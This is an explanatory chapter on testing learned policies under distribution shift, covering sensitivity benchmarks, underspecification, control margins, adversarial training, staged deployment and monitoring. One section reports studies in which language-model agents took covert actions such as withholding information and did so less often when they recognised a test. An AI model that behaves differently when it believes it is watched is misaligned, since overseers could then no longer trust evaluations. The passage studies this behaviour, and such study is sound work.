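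Lally, Kazemi and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Counterfactual Policy Optimisation via Nondeterministic Causal Models*, apply the idea to transitions, where the sensitivity parameter limits how much a hidden cause changes the odds of the next state. For variable $i$, let $s^{-i}$ be the state without it. The benchmark for taking action $a$ in state $s$ is

$$\Delta_i(s,a)=\max_{s'}\max\left(r_i,\frac1{r_i}\right),\qquad r_i=\frac{\mathrm{odds}\,P(s'\mid s,a)}{\mathrm{odds}\,P(s'\mid s^{-i},a)},$$

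with the maximum taken over next states that can occur. They use the largest $\Delta_i$ as the limit, on the assumption that no unrecorded variable influences transitions more than the strongest recorded one.

Their test used a simulator of sepsis treatment with four recorded vital signs. A fifth variable, diabetes, was hidden from the analysis and affected 20% of patients. For diabetic patients, the unscaled benchmark gave results closest to those obtained with the true influence of diabetes. It was too large for the others, because the average dynamics already resembled those of the non-diabetic majority, but the resulting policies still performed about as well. For diabetic patients, the pessimistic estimate of the gain over the observed treatment was 3.4 points, compared with an actual gain of 7.4. Some of that pessimism arises because the optimisation limits ratios of probabilities,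 while the benchmark measures ratios of odds. At a benchmark of 1.5, for example, the optimisation allows a transition probability of 0.5 to rise to 0.75, whereas a limit on the odds would allow only 0.6.

The test used only ten observed trajectories, in one simulator with one hidden variable, so it can't establish the assumption in general. If a hidden variable is no different in kind from the $k$ recorded ones, each of the $k+1$ is equally likely to be the strongest. The assumption fails when the hidden one is strongest, which has probability $1/(k+1)$, or one in five with four vital signs. Hospitals record the variables they already know to be important, which lowers the risk, but doctors also act on impressions that are hard to enter in a form. In the log of 200 patients, frailty changed the odds of treatment by a factor of 2, so a benchmark of 1.5 based on age would have been too low.

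Overlapping variables can make the benchmark misleadingly small. If the record contains both age and retirement status, hiding either one changes little because the other carries most of the same information. The analyst should hide such variables together. Several hidden causes can also act at once, and two that each change the odds by a factor of 1.5 could together change them by a factor of 2.25. The benchmark can also be too large if it is a maximum over rare combinations of features, because a few unusual cases can produce an enormous ratio.

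### Checking against a second method

Sometimes another source of evidence bounds the same quantity under different assumptions. Suppose a second doctor at the hospital receives patients at random and treats 95% of them, and 51% of all her patients both receive the treatment and recover. We don't know how the remaining 5% would have responded to treatment, so the recovery rate if everyone were treated is between 51% and 56%. We can calculate this range without a complete record, but it depends on patients being assigned at random and on the doctor affecting recovery only through the choice of treatment.

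With $\Lambda=1$, the first doctor's log gives a recovery rate of 60%, which is outside this range. The sharp lower bound from the log falls to 56% at $\Lambda=1.2$, so any smaller $\Lambda$ contradicts the second doctor's results. But with only 400 patients, sampling error could raise the range's upper limit from 56% to about 61%, and then even $\Lambda=1$ would be consistent with those results.

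Such a comparison can show that $\Lambda$ is too small but not that it is large enough. A hidden cause may strongly influence the decisions but be only loosely related to recovery, and then the two methods nearly agree. The true $\Lambda$ in this example is 2. A pilot in the new context likewise gives only a lower bound on the radius. If policy A's mean cost in the pilot is 1.45 over enough episodes to rule out chance, the shift has a KL divergence of at least 0.01.

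### What a misjudged radius costs

When an analyst judges a finished policy, a radius that is too small produces a guarantee that the new context can break, and one that is too large rejects a policy that would have worked. When a developer trains a policy for the worst case, the radius also changes the policy. Li and colleagues study this second situation and compare distributionally robust optimization with *robust satisficing*, which replaces the radius with a tolerable cost $\tau$. Robust satisficing looks for the decision with the smallest $k$ such that

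$$\mathbb{E}_Q[C]\le\tau+k\,W_1(Q,P)\quad\text{for every }Q.$$

The cost may exceed $\tau$ in a different context, but only in proportion to the Wasserstein distance.

For a radius $r$ and a true shift of size $d$, their bound on the robust decision's excess cost in the new context contains two terms that depend on $r$:

$$L\max(0,\,d-r)+\Lambda_r.$$

$L$ is the Lipschitz constant of the cost, and $\Lambda_r$ (unrelated to the sensitivity parameter) is the most that a shift within the radius can add to the cost of the decision that was best in the old context. A larger radius covers more of the true shift but raises the penalty $\Lambda_r$. If the old decision is as sensitive as the Lipschitz constant allows, the penalty is $Lr$ and the sum is $L\max(d,r)$, which is never less than the $Ld$ for ordinary training. The bound is therefore better than the one for ordinary training only when the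 old decision is less sensitive than $L$ allows.

In one simulation, ten stores ordered stock before demand was known, at a price of 5, 10 or 20 per unit, and paid 30 per unit for emergency orders. Average demand started at 20 per store and then shifted upward in a known direction by a vector of length 4, or about 1.3 units per store if spread evenly. When the developer assumed too small a rise, the distributionally robust method and robust satisficing both generally had lower costs than ordinary training, and robust satisficing did best if the assumed rise was far too small. When the assumed rise was too large, the result depended on the price of stock. At a price of 5, the distributionally robust method soon ordered so much stock that emergency orders almost disappeared, and its total cost was well above that of ordinary training. At a price of 20, it ordered more cautiously and could outperform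 robust satisficing.

Allowing for a shift of the right size does not help if the method guards against the wrong kind of shift. In a second simulation, with two products, running out of the second cost more, so both robust methods stocked more of it. When demand rose mainly for the first product, assuming a larger shift made both methods perform worse than ordinary training.

### Plotting mean cost against sensitivity

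A developer who can't settle on a radius can train policies with several radii and compare them. Plotting each policy's mean cost in the old context against its worst-case sensitivity shows how much the mean cost rises in exchange for lower sensitivity. For KL divergence, the worst-case sensitivity is proportional to the standard deviation of the cost.

Suppose a setting $x$ gives a mean cost of $10+0.2x^2$ and a standard deviation of $5-2x$. Minimising the worst-case mean under the small-radius rule gives $x=5\sqrt{2\rho}$. The last column shows each policy's worst-case mean if the real shift is as large as 0.02.

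| Training radius | Mean cost | Standard deviation | Worst-case mean at 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.00 | 5 | 11.00 |
| 0.005 | 10.05 | 4 | 10.85 |
| 0.02 | 10.20 | 3 | 10.80 |
| 0.045 | 10.45 | 2 | 10.85 |
| 0.08 | 10.80 | 1 | 11.00 |

Removing the first unit of standard deviation raises the mean cost by only 0.05, while removing the last raises it by 0.35. This is typical of smooth problems, because the mean cost is almost flat near its minimum. A little protection is therefore usually worthwhile even when the evidence for a shift is weak. The exact training radius also matters little here, since the last column shows that radii of 0.005 and 0.045 both come within 0.05 of the best result. The plot doesn't show how large the real shift will be, so it complements the benchmarks but can't replace them.

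### Reporting a curve with benchmarks

A report can then leave the final judgement open to inspection:

1. State the cost limit, the distance measure and the distribution it applies to.
2. Compute the worst-case result over a range of radii or sensitivity parameters that extends past the break-even value.
3. Mark every available benchmark on the curve, with its source.
4. State the break-even value and describe in ordinary terms the change it represents.

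For policy A, with an invented figure for past changes, the result looks like this:

| KL radius | Worst-case mean cost | Benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0019 | 1.19 | Sampling error with 1,000 episodes |
| 0.01 | 1.45 | Shift in recorded features |
| 0.022 | 1.69 | The same, with a factor of 1.5 |
| 0.03 | 1.81 | Largest of 19 past changes |
| 0.044 | 2.00 | Break-even: costly episodes double |

The break-even radius is almost 50% larger than the largest past change. But the worst-case cost rises roughly with the square root of the radius, so at a radius of 0.03 it is already about four fifths of the way from the policy's old mean to the operator's limit.

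## When contexts differ in ways the analysis left out

The curve for policy A covers changes in how often the recorded costs occur, but not costs whose cause never appeared in the records, such as a new type of machine. An *unmodelled difference* is a difference between two contexts that the analysis neither varied nor covered by its radius. A policy can pass every perturbation test and have a good certificate, yet still fail because of an unmodelled difference.

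### Why the test data cannot settle the matter

Suppose engineers test a delivery robot on thousands of trips through a warehouse. They vary its load, the lighting and the number of people in the aisles, but the floor is always dry. Now take two possible environments that are identical as long as the floor is dry. In $E_1$ the robot's policy also works on a wet floor. In $E_2$ the robot slides into the shelves. If $T$ stands for all the test data, every possible data set is equally likely in both environments:

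$$P_{E_1}(T)=P_{E_2}(T).$$

An analysis is a rule that turns $T$ into a verdict. Whatever the rule is, it therefore approves the policy for wet floors equally often in both:

$$\Pr\nolimits_{E_1}(\text{approve})=\Pr\nolimits_{E_2}(\text{approve}).$$

If the engineers want at most a 5% chance of approving the policy in $E_2$, their chance of approving it in $E_1$, where it is safe, is also at most 5%. They could do equally well without any data by approving one policy in 20 at random. More dry trips or better statistics don't help, because the Sobol indices for load and lighting, the certificate for camera errors and the stability of the recorded costs all have the same values in $E_1$ and $E_2$. The unrecorded cost of 200, which made two apparently stable policies fail, was an example of this problem.

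An epidemic model shows how far apart two environments can be when their early data match almost perfectly. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, use the standard equation for the number of infected people $I$ in a population of $N$, of whom $S$ are still susceptible:

$$\frac{dI}{dt}=\beta\,\frac{S}{N}\,I-\frac{I}{D}.$$

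Here $\beta$ is the rate of transmission and $D$ the average number of days a person stays infectious. Early on, nearly everyone is susceptible, so infections grow at the rate $\beta-1/D$, and the data reveal only this difference. If one person is infected at the start, the share of people infected at the peak is about $1-(1+\ln \beta D)/(\beta D)$. These invented values give the same early growth but very different peaks:

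| $\beta$ | $D$ | Early growth per day | Infected at the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 10 | 10% | 15% |
| 0.6 | 2 | 10% | 1.5% |

A planner who has to order hospital beds in the first weeks can't tell from the case counts which row applies. When D'Amour and colleagues fitted the model to early data, the forecast depended on the arbitrary value of $D$ from which the fitting started. Later data would settle the question, but only after the planner has to order the beds. Epidemiologists therefore limit $D$ directly with other evidence, such as measurements of how long patients carry the virus.

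### Assumptions that break the tie

The robot's engineers also need something besides their test data to rule out $E_2$. One option is to assume a limit on how quickly performance can change with the untested factor. If $u$ measures the water on the floor, $u_0=0$ is a dry floor and $J$ is the success rate, a Lipschitz constant $L$ gives

$$J(u)\ge J(u_0)-L\,|u-u_0|.$$

With a success rate of 0.95 on dry floors, $L=0.2$ and $u=1$, the robot succeeds on at least 75% of wet trips. But dry trips contain no information about $L$, so it has to come from physics or other experiments. When the mechanism behind the difference is known, modelling it is often better than bounding its effect. For example, if the tyre manufacturer has measured the tyres' grip on wet concrete, the engineers can put that value into the simulator.

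Another option is to assume that most things stay the same, as Singh and colleagues do by letting only expert-named features shift. Their method also limits how much more common any value can become. If each age group can at most double its share, for instance, an age group missing from the log will still be missing in the worst case. Recorded features have usually been observed to shift at least as much as outcomes do, but an analyst who relies on this in a new setting is also making an assumption.

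If an analysis assumes the wrong kind of shift, allowing a wider range of shifts does not correct the mistake. Choi (2026), in *Conformal Bayes under Continuous Label Shift*, studies intervals meant to contain a new case's outcome with a chosen probability, such as 90%. The method assumes *label shift*, in which the frequencies of the outcomes change but cases with the same outcome look the same as before. The analyst chooses a family of exponential tilts of the outcome distribution. If the outcomes are normal with variance $v^2$, a tilt of $\beta$ moves their mean by $\beta v^2$. If the standard deviation is 3 and the analyst believes the mean has moved by at most 1, the analyst would allow tilts between $-0.11$ and $0.11$.

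Choi finds that the ranges can miss the outcome too often if the family leaves out the true tilt. A larger family reduces this risk but widens the ranges. But if a different sensor in the new context makes cases with the same outcome look different, label shift does not hold, and no tilt in any family describes the new context.

### Policies that behave identically until the task changes

The same argument applies to the choice between policies. Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025), in *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, trained 100 policies to drive a simulated taxi. The taxi picks up passengers and takes them to their destinations, and must not run out of fuel. All the policies learned from the same examples of optimal driving for five jobs, and only the random seed differed. (The "Rashomon effect" is the observation that several models can fit the same data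 equally well while relying on different features.)

The researchers used a model checker, a program that follows a policy through every state it can reach and computes exact probabilities, instead of running sample episodes. On five jobs, 82 of the 100 policies visited the same states, took the same actions and always finished, so no number of test episodes on five jobs could have distinguished them. The researchers then gave five of these policies more jobs. The table shows each policy's probability of finishing all its jobs.

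| Policy | 5 jobs | 6 jobs | 7 jobs | 8 jobs | 9 jobs | 10 jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.23 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 0.875 | 0.176 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.94 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Average of the five | 1.0 | 0.875 | 0.423 | 0.046 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Majority vote | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

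An optimal policy finished all ten jobs every time, so the task remained possible throughout. The policies probably diverged because one of their inputs is the number of finished jobs, and after the fifth job this input has values at which the original task never required a decision.

Gross and colleagues recommend combining the policies, and a majority vote beat the average policy on six and seven jobs. On eight jobs the vote always failed, while policy 2 still finished 23% of the time. The authors also let the model checker choose, in each state, among all the actions that at least one of the five policies would take. The checker found a way of choosing that finished every job, even with ten. So at least one of the five policies would always take the right action, but finding that action required a complete model of the longer task. An operator with only the five-job task could not have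 done this.

D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure *underspecified* if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training context. They trained 50 copies of a common image classifier, again changing only the seed. On ordinary test images, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.11 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, more than 20 times as large. Accuracy on ordinary images did not reliably predict accuracy on the altered ones, so picking the copy with the best ordinary score would have been a poor way to find a robust one.

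Ten copies of a model that detects eye disease in photographs of the retina showed a similar pattern. Their accuracy varied more on photographs from a camera type absent from training than on the standard test set. The probabilities from two of the copies were similarly reliable for each of the four familiar camera types, but their reliability clearly differed for the fifth. These models make single predictions. When copies of a policy act over several steps, early differences between them can also grow.

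A simple check, then, is to train several copies of a policy with different seeds and run the same stress tests on all of them. If the copies differ widely, the training data didn't fully determine the behavior being tested, so it depended on the seed. Agreement is less informative, because every copy may have learned the same mistake. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin-cancer classifier that relied on surgical ink, which doctors had drawn around the lesions they considered cancerous. Retraining it with new seeds would probably have produced more classifiers that relied on ink.

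### Optimal control without a safety margin

A policy can be provably optimal for its model and still fail when a constant in that model is off by 1%. The classic example is the LQG controller, which is the optimal controller for a linear system with random disturbances and noisy measurements. It uses a filter to estimate the state from the measurements, then a fixed rule to turn the estimate into an action. *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978) showed that these controllers are not guaranteed to tolerate any error in the strength of the action, however small.

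His example has two state variables and one measurement $y$:

$$\dot x_1=x_1+x_2+w,\qquad \dot x_2=x_2+m\,u+w,\qquad y=x_1+v.$$

A dot means the rate of change, $w$ is a random disturbance with intensity $\sigma$, $v$ is measurement noise with intensity 1, and $u$ is the control action. The factor $m$ is the strength of the actuator, and the designer assumes that it equals 1. The controller minimises the average of $q(x_1+x_2)^2+u^2$. The solution is

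$$u=-f(\hat x_1+\hat x_2),\qquad f=2+\sqrt{4+q},\qquad d=2+\sqrt{4+\sigma},$$

where $\hat x_1$ and $\hat x_2$ are the estimates and $d$ determines how strongly each new measurement corrects them. The system can be stable only if

$$m<1+\frac{1}{df}.$$

With $q=\sigma=60$, both $f$ and $d$ are 10, and the limit is 1.01. If the actuator is 2% stronger than the designer assumed, any small disturbance eventually doubles about every 16 units of time. An actuator that is too weak is also a problem, since the system becomes unstable below about 0.93. The upper limit shrinks quickly as the designer penalises errors more heavily and assumes stronger disturbances:

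| $q$ and $\sigma$ | $f$ and $d$ | Upper limit on $m$ |
|---|---|---|
| close to 0 | 4 | 1.0625 |
| 60 | 10 | 1.01 |
| 9,600 | 100 | 1.0001 |

The weak point is the filter, which assumes that $m=1$ when it predicts the effect of each action, and its errors feed back into later actions. If the controller could measure both state variables exactly, the same rule with $f=10$ would be stable for every $m$ above 0.2. A simulation that varies the starting state and the noise but keeps $m$ at 1 will not reveal this problem, even over a million episodes.

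Doyle's result rules out a general guarantee, but individual controllers of this kind can still be robust. In the same system, the controller regains nearly all of the missing margin if the designer assumes a very strong disturbance that acts only through the control input. Doyle suggested adding such fictitious noise when designing the filter. The resulting controller is no longer optimal for the real noise, but it tolerates a wrong value of $m$. He concluded that designers must check the margins of each design separately. Anyone with a learned policy that estimates hidden quantities from noisy observations has at least as much reason to do so.

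### Does robustness to artificial changes carry over to natural ones?

Developers often train policies against an adversary, a program that searches for the most harmful small changes. They would like the result to be robust to ordinary changes as well. Korkmaz (2023), in *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, argues that such training can have the opposite effect. The experiments compared ordinarily trained policies for Atari video games with policies from two adversarial methods, SA-DDQN and RADIAL, the method that gave the best certificates on Freeway. The changes were natural ones that are hard to see, such as turning the picture by 1.4 degrees. The measure of harm is

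$$\frac{\text{normal score}-\text{score after the change}}{\text{normal score}-\text{lowest possible score}},$$

which is 0 for no harm and 1 for total failure. These are results for BankHeist, a game about robbing banks:

| Change | SA-DDQN | RADIAL | Ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness and contrast | 0.881 | 0.959 | 0.971 |
| Compression artefacts | 0.960 | 1.000 | 0.984 |
| Blur | 0.003 | 0.985 | 0.983 |
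| Rotation by 1.4 degrees | 1.000 | 0.992 | 1.000 |
| Shift by one pixel in each direction | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.989 |

A shift of one pixel ruined all three policies, including those trained to resist small changes to pixels. But nearly every number in the table is close to 1, so it is hard to tell from the table which policy is more robust, and the one large difference favours SA-DDQN. Korkmaz's claim rests mainly on tests that varied the strength of each change. Over a wide range of brightness settings, the adversarially trained policy collapsed while the ordinary one was almost unaffected. In *Understanding and Diagnosing Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Korkmaz again concludes that certified adversarial training limits generalisation.

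Korkmaz's explanation is that adversarial changes mostly add fine detail to the image, so training against them protects the policy from changes in fine detail but leaves it more exposed to broad ones, such as changes in brightness. The blur result fits this explanation, but the compression result does not fit it well, because compression also alters fine detail and still did almost maximal harm.

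Other results are more encouraging, especially when the adversary disturbs the system's motion rather than the image. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) notes that training against adversarial forces also helps policies cope with changes in friction or mass. Kim and Sreenath (2026), in *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty*, train on simulated environments and give more weight to those in which the current policy does badly. They report better performance than earlier robust methods under dynamics outside the training range. In *HyperSim* (2026), a person abruptly moved the object that a real robot was about to handle. Policies whose training data included adversarial simulated movements succeeded 60% of the time, compared with 25% for a policy trained without them.

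The same policy can also withstand an adversary and fail under a natural change. *Dual-Robust Cross-Domain Offline Reinforcement Learning Against Dynamics Shifts* (2025) tested a method on simulated robots. The method's performance held up at every strength of an adversarial attack but fell by 42.1% under the mildest changes to the shape of the robot's body. The researchers attribute the drop to the training data, which included changes in how the joints move but none in body shape.

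The broadest comparison so far suggests that training a policy against the kind of change developers expect is not enough to make it robust. In *RobustRLlib*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested 17 robust learning methods in 273 settings of changed observations, actions, dynamics, rewards and delays. The robust methods did better than standard ones on average, but both groups became much worse as the changes grew. The kind of change a method was designed for did not reliably predict where it did well. Developers should therefore expect some improvement from robust training but still test the changes that matter.

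### Opponents that self-play never produced

In a game, the opponent is part of the environment. KataGo, a Go program far stronger than any human, learned by playing against itself, so it always faced opponents with much the same style and weaknesses. Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained other programs solely to beat it. By 2023 these adversaries won more than 97% of their games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although human amateurs could beat them. The main attack led KataGo to misjudge a group of stones that formed a circle, and a strong human player learned to use the same attack without a computer's help.

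Testing against ordinary strong players would not have revealed this weakness, because such players hardly ever create these positions. It was also hard to repair. In 2024 Tom Tseng and colleagues tested three defences: training on examples of the attack, repeated rounds of training against new adversaries, and a different type of neural network. Some of the defended programs withstood the known attacks, but newly trained adversaries beat every defended program.

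### When the policy can recognise a test

For language models that act as agents, testing and real use may differ in a factor that few tests vary, namely whether the model takes the situation for a test. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of cases when it sees no sign of a test and never when it recognises one. If it recognises 90% of the tests, the measured rate is

$$0.9\times0+0.1\times2\%=0.2\%,$$

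a tenth of the rate in real use. Running more of the same tests only makes the figure of 0.2% more precise.

In September 2025, Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, and OpenAI reported that they had trained two OpenAI models not to take covert actions, such as secretly withholding information from a user. The rate of such actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. But the models' written reasoning often mentioned that the situation might be a test. When the researchers altered that reasoning, covert actions became rarer if it treated the situation as a test and more common if it did not. The researchers therefore could not rule out that the rates fell partly because the models recognised the tests.

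Later that month, Anthropic reported that its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 had voiced such suspicions in about 13% of the transcripts from an automated audit. This count misses any recognition that the model did not put into words. When Anthropic suppressed internal signals associated with recognising a test, some kinds of misbehaviour became more frequent. Both experiments let the tester vary recognition, which the ordinary tests did not. They do not show how often the models would misbehave in real use, because altered reasoning and suppressed signals are themselves unusual conditions.

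### A thousand episodes in one context

The most direct remedy is to try the policy in real contexts that were not used to train or adjust it. A real warehouse, for example, differs from the test site in many ways at once, including some that nobody thought to list. Trying the policy there can reveal failures caused by these differences, though the failures may be hard to explain.

The number of contexts limits what such a trial can establish. Suppose the analyst draws $n$ contexts at random from all those where the policy might be used, and it fails in none of them. If the true share of contexts in which it fails is $p$, the chance of this result is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this chance to 5% gives the largest failure rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

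$$p=1-0.05^{1/n}.$$

| Contexts without a failure | Failure rate still possible |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

A thousand successful episodes in a single warehouse belong in the first row. If the analyst mistakes them for a thousand contexts, the formula gives a failure rate of at most 0.3%. That figure may be correct for the next episode in the same warehouse, but it does not apply to a new warehouse.

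The number of episodes does matter for the average success rate, though less than one might think. With $K$ contexts, $M$ episodes in each, and a correlation of $c$ between the results of two episodes in the same context, the data are worth about

$$\frac{KM}{1+(M-1)c}$$

independent episodes. For 20 contexts, 50 episodes each and a correlation of 0.2, this is about 93 instead of 1,000. Running 500 episodes in each context raises it only to 99, and no number of episodes can raise it above $K/c=100$. Doubling the number of contexts doubles it.

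The calculation also depends on how the analyst chose the contexts. If one company's 20 hospitals all use the same record system, and that system causes the failure, they effectively count as one hospital. Hospitals that volunteer for a trial may have better equipment than the rest. If the developers change the policy because of what they saw in the 20 contexts, those contexts are no longer held out, and the revised policy must be tested on new ones.

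### Staged use and monitoring

When nobody can collect enough contexts in advance, the operator can still limit the damage from a failure by deploying the policy in stages. Suppose 100 hospitals plan to adopt a policy, and it has an independent 10% chance of failing in each. If all start on the same day, about ten will have failures. If 20 randomly chosen hospitals start first, about two of them will, and the chance that at least one failure appears before the other 80 begin is $1-0.9^{20}\approx88\%$. This works only if the failure shows up during the first stage. A first stage from May to August won't show how the policy handles the winter flu season.

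An earlier and safer stage is to let the policy make recommendations while doctors continue to decide. The hospital then sees which patients the policy would be used for and where its recommendations differ from the doctors' decisions, but it sees outcomes only for the treatments the doctors chose. This can reveal an unfamiliar kind of patient, but the hospital can't learn whether a familiar treatment has stopped working for patients who would receive it only under the policy.

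During use, a monitor can check for unfamiliar inputs and pass those cases to a person or a simpler rule. One way to detect them is to run several separately trained copies of the policy and compare their outputs. Pairs of image classifiers trained by D'Amour and colleagues disagreed on 24.5% of ordinary test images and on 50.9% of images that showed the same kinds of object in unusual settings. This comparison doesn't require correct answers, so it can flag a case before the outcome is known, but it misses cases where all the copies make the same mistake.

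False alarms can take up much of the operator's time. Suppose 1% of cases are unfamiliar, and the monitor flags 90% of these and 5% of the rest. It then flags

$$0.01\times0.9+0.99\times0.05\approx5.9\%$$

of all cases, and only about 15% of those are actually unfamiliar. A hospital with 1,000 patients a week would have to review about 59 cases to catch nine of the ten unfamiliar ones.

Input monitoring also works only if the difference shows up in what the policy observes. The delivery robot's camera may pick up the shine of a wet floor, but the robot can't detect a worn tyre until it brakes. A conditional shift, such as a drug no longer working because a new strain of bacteria has appeared, may change nothing in the patients' records until the results arrive. The operator therefore has to monitor outcomes as well, which means waiting for them to occur. If a treatment's success becomes clear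 only after a year, a year's worth of patients will have received it before the first reliable warning.
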